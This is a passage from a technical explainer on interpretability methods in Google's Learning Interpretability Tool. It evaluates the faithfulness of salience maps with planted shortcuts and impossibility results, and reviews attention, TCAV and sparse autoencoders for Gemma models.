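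The methods' scores aren't on the same scale either. A LIME weight is an estimated change in the model's output, while a gradient norm is a rate of change that LIT has rescaled, so 0.4 on one map doesn't mean the same as 0.4 on another. Gradient methods also score the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text. Comparing which words rank near the top of each map is safer than comparing the numbers.

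### Looking for patterns across many texts

Each of these maps explains only one text. If "not" is bright in one review, the model may ignore the rest of the sentence whenever "not" appears, or it may have read this sentence correctly. A developer could look through hundreds of maps to find out, but that is tedious and some patterns are hard to spot by eye. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, proposed grouping texts by the tokens that mattered to the model.

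Their method, *salience clustering*, turns each map into a list of salience scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. If a token appears more than once in the text, the list uses its score furthest from zero. In most of their experiments, Ebert and colleagues kept only the five highest scores and set the rest to zero. They rescaled the lists to the same overall magnitude so that texts with larger scores wouldn't dominate. They then used *k-means*, a standard algorithm, to sort the lists into a chosen number of groups. Two reviews of different films can end up in the same group if the same tokens stood out in both.

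Ebert and colleagues first tried this on data where they knew the answer. They added made-up tokens to film reviews so that certain pairs of them determined the label, and trained BERT on the result until it followed this rule. They then clustered the test reviews that the model had assigned to one class into three groups, using salience scores from Grad L2 Norm. One group contained all 227 reviews with a planted pair and no others. But this was an easy test, because clustering BERT's embeddings of the reviews gave the same perfect result without any salience scores.

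The method proved more useful on real reviews from IMDB, a film website. Ebert and colleagues took 2,500 reviews that a BERT classifier had classified as negative and sorted them into five groups. Most groups had top tokens like "terrible", "awful" and "boring". One group's top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Its reviews contained ratings like "3 out of 10", which reveal the label, so the model could classify them without using the rest of the text. At least 12 per cent of all the IMDB reviews contained such a rating.

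About 98 per cent of the reviews in that group contained a rating, but the group held only half of the 245 sampled reviews that had one. Most of the others had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens, so they ended up in different groups. Clustering BERT's embeddings had worked very well on the planted tokens, but here only 12 per cent of the reviews in even its best group had a rating. The choice of salience method also mattered, since scores from Integrated Gradients did poorly. LIT lets users run the clustering with any of its token-based salience methods, so uninformative groups may be due to the scores used.

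Ebert and colleagues also examined a classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. In a map of its salience lists, harmless comments that all began with "redirect talk:" formed a tight group. Software had generated these comments, which made up more than 1 per cent of the test data but were little help in judging whether the model recognised toxic language.

Ebert and colleagues averaged the salience scores over all the toxic training comments to get a list of ten tokens to which the model might be overreacting. They inserted each token at a random place in 10,000 harmless comments, which raised the model's probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average. Ten tokens chosen only by how strongly they were associated with the toxic label raised it by 0.31. The salience scores therefore helped, but a developer could have found tokens with about three quarters of the effect by simple counting.

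LIT includes what PAIR calls a basic implementation of salience clustering. A user selects some or all of the dataset, picks a salience method and runs the clustering, and LIT lists the top tokens for each cluster. The user must then read the texts to work out what those in each cluster have in common. Because the lists ignore word order, the method can't tell "3 out of 10" from "10 out of 3". It also can't detect when a model relies on text length or decides on entailment from the hypothesis alone.

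## How well do the scores match what a classifier relies on?

Researchers can't check a salience map against a right answer, because nobody knows in advance which words a classifier used. They have tried several substitutes, each with a flaw. Comparing the map with the words people pick as important measures only whether it looks sensible to them. Checking whether two methods agree helps only if you already trust one of them.

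One common test deletes or masks the highest-scoring words and measures how far the prediction falls. But text with many gaps is rare in the training data of a classifier trained on complete sentences, so the prediction may fall just because the input is unfamiliar. Retraining the classifier on text with gaps removes that problem, but then the test applies to a different model. Another test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with the completeness property pass this test trivially, so Integrated Gradients would do well whatever the classifier relied on.

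### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2020 paper on LIT, avoided this problem by creating classifiers where they knew which tokens mattered. They planted a *shortcut* in the training data, a rule that predicts the label there but has nothing to do with the task. After confirming that the classifier had learned the rule, they measured how highly each salience method ranked the planted tokens.

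Bastings and colleagues demonstrate an example in LIT where the planted tokens are two invented words, "zeroa" and "onea". They inserted both words at random places in copies of some film reviews and set the label by their order. If "zeroa" came first, they labelled the review negative, as in "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". They also put only one of the words into some other reviews and kept their original labels, so that the model couldn't predict the label from either word alone or treat every review with an odd word as a special case. The extra reviews made the training data 20 per cent larger.

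Two checks showed that the model used the planted words. Bastings and colleagues tested it on texts that all contained the shortcut, and its accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent in every experiment. Models trained on the original data got 50 per cent on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Planting the shortcut lowered average accuracy on the unaltered test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points.

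They used three types of shortcut. With a *single token*, one invented word determines the label. With a *token in context*, that word determines the label only if another invented word is also present. The *ordered pair* is the "zeroa" and "onea" rule. They planted each type in three datasets: short film reviews averaging 20 tokens, IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic. On each of the nine resulting datasets they trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text one token at a time.

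The main measure was *precision*, the share of the planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking. For a planted pair, a method scores 1 if it ranks both tokens in the top two places and 0.5 if it ranks only one of them there. Ranking tokens at random scored 0.1 or less. The table shows the precision of each of LIT's four methods, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
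|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad L2 Norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Grad·Input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The placeholder is the token for a hidden word in BERT and for an unknown word in the LSTM.

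Grad L2 Norm, the simplest of the four methods, was clearly the best for BERT. It scored at least 0.99 on seven of the nine datasets, and its lowest score was 0.87, on the long IMDB reviews with a token in context. For the LSTM it was the worst of the four overall, and on the two-token shortcuts it typically found one token and missed the other. LIME did reasonably well on both models. Success on the single-token shortcut did not reliably predict success on the harder ones. For example, Grad·Input found the LSTM's single token every time in the IMDB reviews, but its precision on those reviews fell to 0.35 for a token in context.

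Minor settings mattered as much as the choice of method. On BERT, averaging the entries of each gradient instead of taking its length cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. Increasing LIME's copies from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on BERT's single token in the Wikipedia comments from 0.67 to 0.98, but going to 3,000 added little.

The baseline matters most for LIT users. In their summary for Google's research blog, Bastings and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.71 on the ordered pair in short reviews when it used the placeholder baseline. With a zero baseline, which LIT typically uses, precision was 0.31, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 didn't help.

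### Why BERT and the LSTM gave different rankings

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's *residual connections* may be one reason. These add a layer's input to its output, which may let gradients reach the embeddings with less noise. They didn't test this hypothesis. It would help explain why the gradient's length is informative in BERT, but Grad·Input uses the same gradients and did badly.

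The paper's figures for *mean rank*, which is how far down a method's ranking a reader must go to find all the planted tokens, suggest that Grad·Input has a problem with sign. When a single token was planted in short reviews, Grad·Input on BERT ranked it first 29 per cent of the time, yet its mean rank was 17, compared with 11 for a random ordering. The token must therefore have averaged about 23rd whenever it wasn't first, which is the bottom of the list in reviews of roughly 20 tokens. The same arithmetic gives the same result for the other two datasets. Grad·Input seems to have given the planted token an extreme score nearly every time, but often a negative one, as if the token counted against the prediction it had caused. Grad L2 Norm avoids this problem because its scores can't be negative.

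LIT's guidance follows these results fairly closely. Bastings and colleagues recommend Grad L2 Norm for checking that BERT classifiers with a single input text haven't learned simplistic patterns. In its tutorial, PAIR advises against relying much on Grad·Input for its film-review classifier because that model isn't an LSTM. This advice goes slightly beyond the evidence, since Bastings and colleagues tested only one size of BERT and warned that results might differ for models of another size or depth.

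Grad L2 Norm also has a weakness that the planted-token test couldn't reveal. When PAIR changed "a sometimes tedious film" to "a sometimes exciting film", the prediction flipped from negative to positive with very high confidence. The maps from the signed methods changed substantially, but the Grad L2 Norm map, which has no signs, hardly did.

All of these numbers come from a single training run per model, on English texts with two possible labels. The shortcuts were simple and based on particular words. The methods could rank differently for a classifier that relies on grammar or on the overlap between two sentences. BERT and LSTMs were standard text classifiers when Bastings and colleagues did this work, but the BERT model had only about 110 million parameters, and the results don't show how the methods perform on models like Gemma.

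### A test that doesn't need planted words

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) objects to the planting approach because a developer's real classifier has no planted words. If faithfulness varies with the model and the task, as Bastings and colleagues themselves found, a result for a model trained on altered data may not hold for the one the developer wants to use.

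They went back to masking the important words, but first trained the classifier on masked texts so that these would no longer be unusual inputs. In each training batch, they left half the texts intact and masked a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. They did this with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 16 datasets, without losing accuracy on ordinary text. In a statistical test on the model's internal embeddings, masked texts also generally counted as normal inputs, which they didn't for conventionally trained versions.

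To test a salience method, Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens, recalculated the scores for the rest, and repeated this until every token was masked. If the model's performance fell faster than it did when they masked tokens at random, the method was faithful to some degree. A faithfulness score of 0 means the method did no better than random, and 100 means that performance dropped immediately to its fully masked level. Methods that give tokens signed scores can exceed 100, because masking only the words that support the right label can push the model towards the wrong one.

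| Method | Film reviews | Question answering (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad L2 Norm | 40 | 96 |
| Grad·Input | −12 | 66 |
| Grad·Input, ignoring signs | 24 | 92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 106 | 136 |
| Integrated Gradients, ignoring signs | 45 | 98 |
| Leave-one-out | 171 | 136 |

Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records the change in the output. Like LIME, which the study didn't test, it only needs to query the model. The study's version of Grad L2 Norm differs slightly from LIT's because it takes gradients over the whole vocabulary instead of over the numbers in the embedding.

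These results are more encouraging for salience scores, since most of the methods beat random masking. They also support the suspicion about Grad·Input, which was again the worst method and did worse than random on film reviews until Madsen and colleagues ignored the signs. But the two studies disagree about Integrated Gradients. With a zero baseline, it was no better than Grad·Input at finding planted words in BERT, but here, also with a zero baseline, it easily beat Grad L2 Norm. Much of that lead comes from its signs, which help on this test, and without them the two methods perform almost equally.

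The special training may also account for some of the difference. Madsen and colleagues suspect that it makes gradients better behaved, but they couldn't run the same test on a conventionally trained RoBERTa. Masking would be unfamiliar to that model, so the result would be meaningless. They have therefore shown that scores can be fairly faithful for a classifier trained this way. Someone with an existing classifier would have to retrain it, for roughly twice as long by their estimate, before testing its maps this way.

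### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that some methods can't be guaranteed to beat guessing when used to infer how a model would respond to a change in its input. The theorem applies to methods that are complete (their scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ), the score of feature *j* depends only on *f*ⱼ.

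Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and decides by some rule based on the scores. The rule's *specificity* is its chance of recognising a rising model, and its *sensitivity* is its chance of recognising a falling one, both taken in the worst case over all the models the user might be facing. For any rule and any complete and linear method, the theorem states that

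specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee a better result than a coin toss. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as responding to a feature and ignoring it.

The first main condition is that the baseline lies outside the small range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

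A model with one input number shows why this happens. Suppose models A and B both output 0 when the number is 0 (the baseline) and 1 when it is 2 (the input). Any complete method must give the number a score of 1 in both models. But as the number goes from 1.5 to 2.5, A's output could rise from 0.5 to 1.5 while B's falls from 1.5 to 0.5. A small increase in the input would then raise A's output and lower B's, but the score can't distinguish the two models. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

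The theorem covers only one of LIT's four methods, Integrated Gradients, because the other three aren't complete. Saturation, for example, breaks completeness for Grad·Input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature. However, methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable. In their experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, Integrated Gradients was close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

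None of these experiments used text, and the theorem describes the worst case. A trained classifier isn't an arbitrary function, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure from the data or the training might help the scores in practice. It did for the LSTM, where Integrated Gradients found the single planted token almost every time. People who edit a text also usually swap or delete whole words, which isn't a small change to an embedding. But the theorem does undermine a common argument for Integrated Gradients, that it deserves trust because it is complete.

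Two other works raise a related problem with features that tend to occur together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make separate scores fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. The ordered pair suggests a different reason to score groups, because a map can colour "zeroa" and "onea" but can't show that their order decides the label.

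Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on changed inputs. This is guaranteed to work if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. By their formula, five runs give a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting that a model responds to one feature, for a 5 per cent change in the feature and a 1 per cent change in the output. With ten features that can change together, they put the number of runs at roughly 20,000.

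### Scores as hypotheses

In its tutorial, PAIR calls salience methods "an entry point for developing hypotheses", which users should then test on altered texts. For the review of the actress's performance, the three maps differed on "actress" and "her". When PAIR changed the words to "actor" and "his", the model still classified the review as negative with about the same confidence, so the gender of those words made little difference, at least for that review.

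This is a good reply to the impossibility theorem, because Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model on changed inputs. But it means that the edit provides the evidence and the map only suggests where to look, so a user who stops at the map has learned nothing certain about the model. Other sources of suggestions, such as the simple word counts that Ebert and colleagues tried, are then alternatives to the map.

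Faithfulness still matters, because a user can rule out a false lead with one edit but may never test a relevant word that the map scores low. For BERT on the IMDB reviews, a developer reading down the Grad·Input ranking would have had to go through 189 tokens on average to find both tokens of the ordered pair, compared with two using Grad L2 Norm.

PAIR doesn't follow its own advice consistently either. The same tutorial suggests fixing failures in a live product, such as wrong search results, by using the maps to find the words behind the wrong label and then changing the model or training data. It doesn't mention testing the explanation first, although a repair based on a wrong explanation could be expensive.

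Developers who depend on these maps can plant a shortcut in a copy of their training data and measure how often their chosen method misses it. This takes little compute for small classifiers. Bastings and colleagues needed 35 hours on Google's AI chips for all their experiments. But the test only covers the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to plant, and developers need the map most for the kinds nobody suspects.

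## What do LIT's views inside the model show, and what has followed them for Gemma?

A salience map shows which words affected a prediction, but not what the model did with them. LIT has three other tools for examining the model's internals. The attention view shows how much each token draws on the others, the embedding projector maps which texts the model represents in similar ways, and TCAV tests whether a prediction is sensitive to a concept the user chooses. All three work only if the wrapper returns the relevant internal numbers. For Gemma, researchers can now also use sparse autoencoders, which are meant to list the concepts a model represents without anyone specifying them in advance.

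### The attention view

BERT and Gemma are both *transformers*, networks whose layers use attention to mix information between tokens. For token *i*, each attention head gives every token *j* a weight:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ₘ / √*d*)

The head calculates **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ, each a list of *d* numbers, from the embeddings of tokens *i* and *j*. The weights *a*ᵢⱼ for token *i* add up to 1. The head also calculates another list of numbers, **v**ⱼ, for each token *j*, and its output for token *i* is Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ.

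LIT draws these weights for each layer and head. A BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads, so a 12-token sentence produces 20,736 weights. Tenney and colleagues suggest looking through the heads for patterns.

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that the token mattered, because the model multiplies the weight by the token's **v**. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a **v** of length 0.1 contributes a list of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a **v** of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, over five times as much, yet the attention view would make it look unimportant.

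In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained models for text classification, question answering and entailment, mostly recurrent networks with one attention layer. The attention weights usually correlated only weakly with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving a word out. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words, the output often barely changed. They could also often find a very different set of weights that produced almost the same prediction. They argued that if both sets lead to the same prediction, it is hard to call either one the reason for it.

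Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time without changing the rest of the model, although the two had been learned together. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They then gave the weights to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. The original weights helped this model more than the alternative ones did, so they contained information about the task. But on some datasets, a model with equal weights for every word did about as well as one with learned attention, so the weights could explain little there. They also pointed out that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

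In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jasmijn Bastings, who co-wrote the LIT paper, and Katja Filippova questioned the debate over using attention as an explanation. They argued that people who use it this way generally want to know which input words led to a prediction, and that salience methods are designed to answer that question. A gradient covers the whole calculation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step. Because embeddings in later layers also depend on the surrounding words, a large weight on the position of "not" isn't necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

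This argument is convincing for anyone who wants to rank words, but it doesn't guarantee that the salience map is right. Bastings and colleagues later found that Grad·Input missed more than half of the words they had planted for BERT. The attention view is more useful for questions about the heads themselves, such as whether one links pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Even then, a user would have to disable the head to find out whether the prediction depends on it.

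### The embedding projector

The embedding projector plots each text in a dataset as a point. BERT's embedding of a text is typically a list of 768 numbers, and LIT reduces it to three so that the user can see it. One way to do this is principal component analysis (PCA):

**z** = **W**ᵀ(**h** − **μ**)

**h** is the embedding, **μ** is the average embedding in the dataset, and the columns of **W** are the three directions in which the embeddings vary most. **z** contains the point's three coordinates. Two texts that differ only in a fourth direction appear at the same spot. The other option, UMAP, finds each text's nearest neighbours in the full space and keeps them close together on the map as far as possible. It is often better at separating small groups, but the distance between two groups may mean little.

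Users can rotate the map and colour the points by label or prediction. A cluster of wrong predictions could help a developer find a type of text that the model handles badly.

LIT can also compare full embeddings without flattening them. Tenney and colleagues used this to investigate a mistake by T5, a Google model they were using to summarise news articles. T5 had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain", giving the word "by" a probability of 28.7 per cent. They retrieved the 25 training examples with the closest embeddings, in which "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They took this as a sign that the training data had pushed T5 towards the phrase. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare these counts with those in other sports articles or retrain T5 without the examples.

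In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and six colleagues raised a more general problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Four of the seven had also worked on LIT. The team looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a given *neuron* (one of the numbers that a layer calculates) and often saw an obvious theme. With sentences from another dataset, the same neuron often seemed to stand for something else. Combinations of neurons had the same problem. The team attributed this to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset and to differences in the geometry of BERT's embeddings between datasets.

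This applies to the projector because a PCA axis is a combination of neurons. If the reviews at one end of an axis all discuss acting, a developer can't conclude that the direction represents acting in BERT. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose testing the interpretation on several datasets, and LIT can load more than one. The problem matters less if the developer only wants to find unusual groups in the current dataset, because that doesn't depend on what the direction means in other data.

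### Testing a concept with TCAV

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) lets the user test whether a model is sensitive to a chosen concept. Google PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV* applies it to a BERT classifier of film reviews, with acting as the concept. The user searches the reviews for "acting", "actor" or "actress" and saves the 28 matches as a group.

LIT then trains a linear classifier to tell the embeddings of these 28 reviews from those of randomly chosen ones. The direction that points from the random reviews towards the acting reviews is the *concept activation vector*, **v**. For each review *x* in the class under study, LIT calculates whether the score for that class, *f*, would rise or fall if the embedding **h**(*x*) moved slightly in that direction. This is the gradient multiplied by **v**, and the TCAV score is the share of reviews for which it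 is positive:

TCAV = |{*x* in *X* : ∇*f*(**h**(*x*)) · **v** > 0}| / |*X*|

*X* is the set of reviews in the class. The score for "acting" and the positive class was about 0.91. Random groups usually score close to 0.5, so moving towards "acting" made the model's prediction more positive unusually often.

Google PAIR calls this a "strong positive effect" and tells users that a longer bar means greater influence. But the formula counts only the signs. If the values for four reviews were +0.01, +0.02, +0.01 and −3, the score would be 0.75, even though the one negative effect is far larger than the others combined. A score of 0.91 shows that the effect is consistent, but the effect could still be tiny.

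LIT needs a significance test because any group of texts, even a random one, produces a vector. PAIR explains that LIT calculates 15 scores using the concept group against different random groups of the same size, and another 15 using random groups against each other. A *t*-test then estimates how likely a difference this large between the two sets of scores would be if the concept were no different from a random group. If that probability, *p*, is above 0.05, LIT rejects the result and shows a warning in place of the score. Reviews that mentioned music failed the test, so PAIR concluded that music had no specific effect on this classifier. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the test can miss a small effect.

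The main objection to TCAV is that a group of examples rarely has only one thing in common. Google PAIR gives the example of a dataset in which every review that mentions music happens to be glowing. The vector would partly represent praise, and the score for "music" would be high whether or not music affected the model's predictions. The *t*-test can't detect this, because glowing reviews do differ from a random group. The 28 acting reviews could have the same problem, and the tutorial doesn't give their labels.

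In response, Google PAIR advises users to read their examples, collect at least 15, and choose a comparison group that shares the unwanted property. For instance, a user could compare glowing reviews that mention music with glowing reviews that don't. In LIT, this is called *relative TCAV*. Google PAIR used it to test for gender bias by taking every review that contained "actor", making copies with "actress" instead, and comparing the two groups. The difference was not significant. This fits the result of PAIR's earlier edit of a single review, and it draws on many reviews. With very small groups, though, LIT makes only one comparison and reports the score without a significance test.

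The warning from Bolukbasi and colleagues also applies to TCAV. A TCAV vector is a direction that someone has named after looking at one dataset, and the name may not fit that direction in another dataset.

### Sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. Looking at a model's neurons one by one doesn't solve this, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) calls this problem *polysemanticity*. One suspected cause is *superposition*. A layer may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

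A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it as two steps. An encoder turns a layer's numbers **x** into a much longer list **f**, and a decoder uses the list to rebuild **x**:

**f** = σ(**W**ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = **W**_d**f** + **b**_d

Each entry of **f** is the strength of one *internal feature*, and each column of **W**_d is that feature's direction. The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the autoencoder learns separately for each feature. In its basic form, training minimises

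‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₀

where ‖**f**‖₀ is the number of features that aren't zero. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild **x** accurately from few features, and λ sets how much each extra one costs.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies **x** by each direction, with a threshold of 4.8 and no **b** terms. For **x** = (3, 4), the products are 3, 4 and 5. Only the third feature passes the threshold, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives exactly (3, 4). The first two features could also have rebuilt **x**, but the penalty would have been 2λ instead of λ. For **x** = (3, 4.5), only the third feature is active again, and it gives (3.24, 4.32), so the autoencoder misses a small part of what the layer contained.

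The real ones in Gemma Scope 2 are much larger, with between about 16,000 and a million features. They are trained with a target of roughly 10 to 150 features active at a time.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) announced the first suite of interpretability tools, for Gemma 2, on 31 July 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) followed on 19 December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, and believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Those figures describe the effort but are little evidence of how useful the tools are.

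The second suite also has versions for the chat models. McDougall and colleagues trained these further on Gemma's own replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations. On Neuronpedia, an open-source website for examining the insides of language models, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets people browse safety-related features of the 27B chat model.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes *transcoders*, which take the input to part of a layer and predict that part's output, whereas autoencoders rebuild the numbers at one point in the model. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer activate features in later ones. McDougall and colleagues did this for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" on the 1B chat model. Transcoders that spanned several layers needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence on the output than transcoders trained on one layer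 at a time. But the team trained transcoders spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, because the computing resources needed rise steeply with the number of layers.

To interpret a feature, someone has to read the texts that activate it and guess what they share, so Google DeepMind writes cautiously that one feature "seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails". McDougall and colleagues automated this step for testing. They showed a language model some passages that activated a feature and some that didn't, and had it write a description. The model then used the description to sort a shuffled set of passages into the two groups. Features that were active less often tended to score slightly better. A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active on similar text, but it may not do so on very different text.

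### What an internal feature can show

Google DeepMind illustrated its announcement with two replies from a language model. The default reply is that the model has no feelings or personal preferences. With a set of "pirate" features turned up, the reply is in the voice of a pirate whose favourite activity is plundering for treasure.

The replies suggest that the prompt was an ordinary question about what the model likes to do. Suppose that it was, and that it didn't mention pirates. To turn up a feature, a researcher adds a multiple of its direction to the layer's numbers while the model is running:

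**x**′ = **x** + *c***d**

Here **d** is the direction of the pirate feature, and *c* sets how strongly to push in that direction. The later layers then continue from **x**′, and the model writes like a pirate even though the prompt is the same in both runs.

A salience map of the pirate reply could only attribute it to words in the question. It might highlight "favourite" or "activity", and might even measure their influence correctly, but no word in the prompt would explain the pirate content. Deleting words one at a time wouldn't reveal the cause either. Inspecting the model's internal features would show the pirate feature at an unusually high value, because features can show what the model has represented, including things that no single word expresses.

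The two approaches can also share the same arithmetic. If **g** is the gradient of the output with respect to **x**, a researcher can score feature *i* as

score(*i*) = *f*ᵢ(**g** · **d**ᵢ)

where *f*ᵢ is the feature's strength and **d**ᵢ its direction. This is Grad·Input with features in place of tokens. In the default reply, a pirate feature with a strength of zero would score zero. In the pirate reply, it would probably score high. The method also keeps Grad·Input's problem with saturation.

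The developer chose this example and gave no success rate. It shows that adjusting the features changes the reply, but not that Gemma normally relies on them. A user could also simply ask Gemma to talk like a pirate, and a salience map might well then highlight that request. Features would be most useful when a model behaves oddly and nothing visible in the prompt explains why. To show that they help in such cases, a researcher would have to find a feature that became active without intervention, switch it off and see the behaviour stop.

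### Known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders

McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features completely. The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on the width the researcher chooses. A wider autoencoder finds features that a narrower one doesn't, and it may split a broad feature into several specific ones, so that "scams" might become separate features for fake invoices and fake lotteries.

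*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that features can collapse, duplicate or absorb one another if the training isn't set up well. Absorption is a particular problem for anyone who uses a feature as a detector. If a specific feature for fake lotteries takes over those cases, the general "scams" feature may not activate on them, and users couldn't tell this from its name. Google DeepMind used a method called Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2 to reduce absorption. It makes the autoencoder rebuild **x** with smaller sets of its features as well as with the full set, which encourages it to keep the general ones.

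Researchers also have no list of a model's true features, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) argues that without one, nobody can verify whether a feature is real or an artefact of how the autoencoder rebuilds the numbers. Bastings and colleagues faced the same difficulty with salience maps and solved it by planting words. *Sparse Transformer* builds a model in which only a fixed number of neurons can be active at once, as a more controlled setting for testing such tools. McDougall and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

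The strongest evidence against sparse autoencoders comes from comparisons with simpler methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers using labelled examples. All six people who wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper were among this study's eight authors, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of hostile critics.

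TCAV essentially trains a linear probe to find its concept vector. So for a developer who already knows which concept to look for and has examples of it, this older approach may take fewer resources and work better than an autoencoder. The remaining reason to use autoencoders is to find things that nobody thought to look for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) weakens that case too. Simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results in spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, two uses where autoencoders had at first looked promising. The paper doesn't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

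Google DeepMind's researchers have changed their priorities accordingly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work it can test on current models. Gemma Scope 2 came out less than three weeks after that talk. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team wrote that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders) but hoped the release would be useful to others.

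### Work on Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes the suite for Gemma 3 and lists nothing for Gemma 4. Independent researchers have started to build tools for Gemma 4 themselves. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers an autoencoder for the 31B model. The autoencoder's name suggests that it has about 131,000 features at layer 30. People can browse these features on Neuronpedia but can't run new text through the autoencoder there.

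The most extensive set covers all 60 layers of the same model. In *60 Layers of Interpretability*, Kruger reports training an autoencoder with 43,008 features for each layer and publishing 50 "interpreted and verified" features from each, which Claude and GPT-4o labelled independently. The verification is Kruger's own, and the 3,000 labelled features are about 0.1 per cent of the roughly 2.6 million he trained.

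For the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B, shaw (2026) provides a set of autoencoders in *gemma-loupe*. They were trained on English web pages, and shaw warns that their features may be worse for other languages. The set covers the 35 layers that process text but leaves out the layers for images and sound. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes a model with no separate encoder for images, so an autoencoder trained only on text could miss much of what that model's layers represent.

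## How does LIT test an explanation by changing the input?

LIT tests an explanation by running the model on an edited copy of a text and comparing the output with that for the original. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of "negative" for a review *x*, and *x*′ is the edited copy, then the effect of the edit is *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*). This measures the effect directly, so the result doesn't depend on a baseline or a kernel width, whereas a salience score can only estimate such an effect.

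If deleting one word changes the prediction, the prediction depended on that word in that text. The edit doesn't show how the model used the word or whether the word matters in other texts. If the prediction doesn't change, the word may still have contributed to it, because another word, such as "awful", may have been enough to keep it the same.

### Ways of making an edited text

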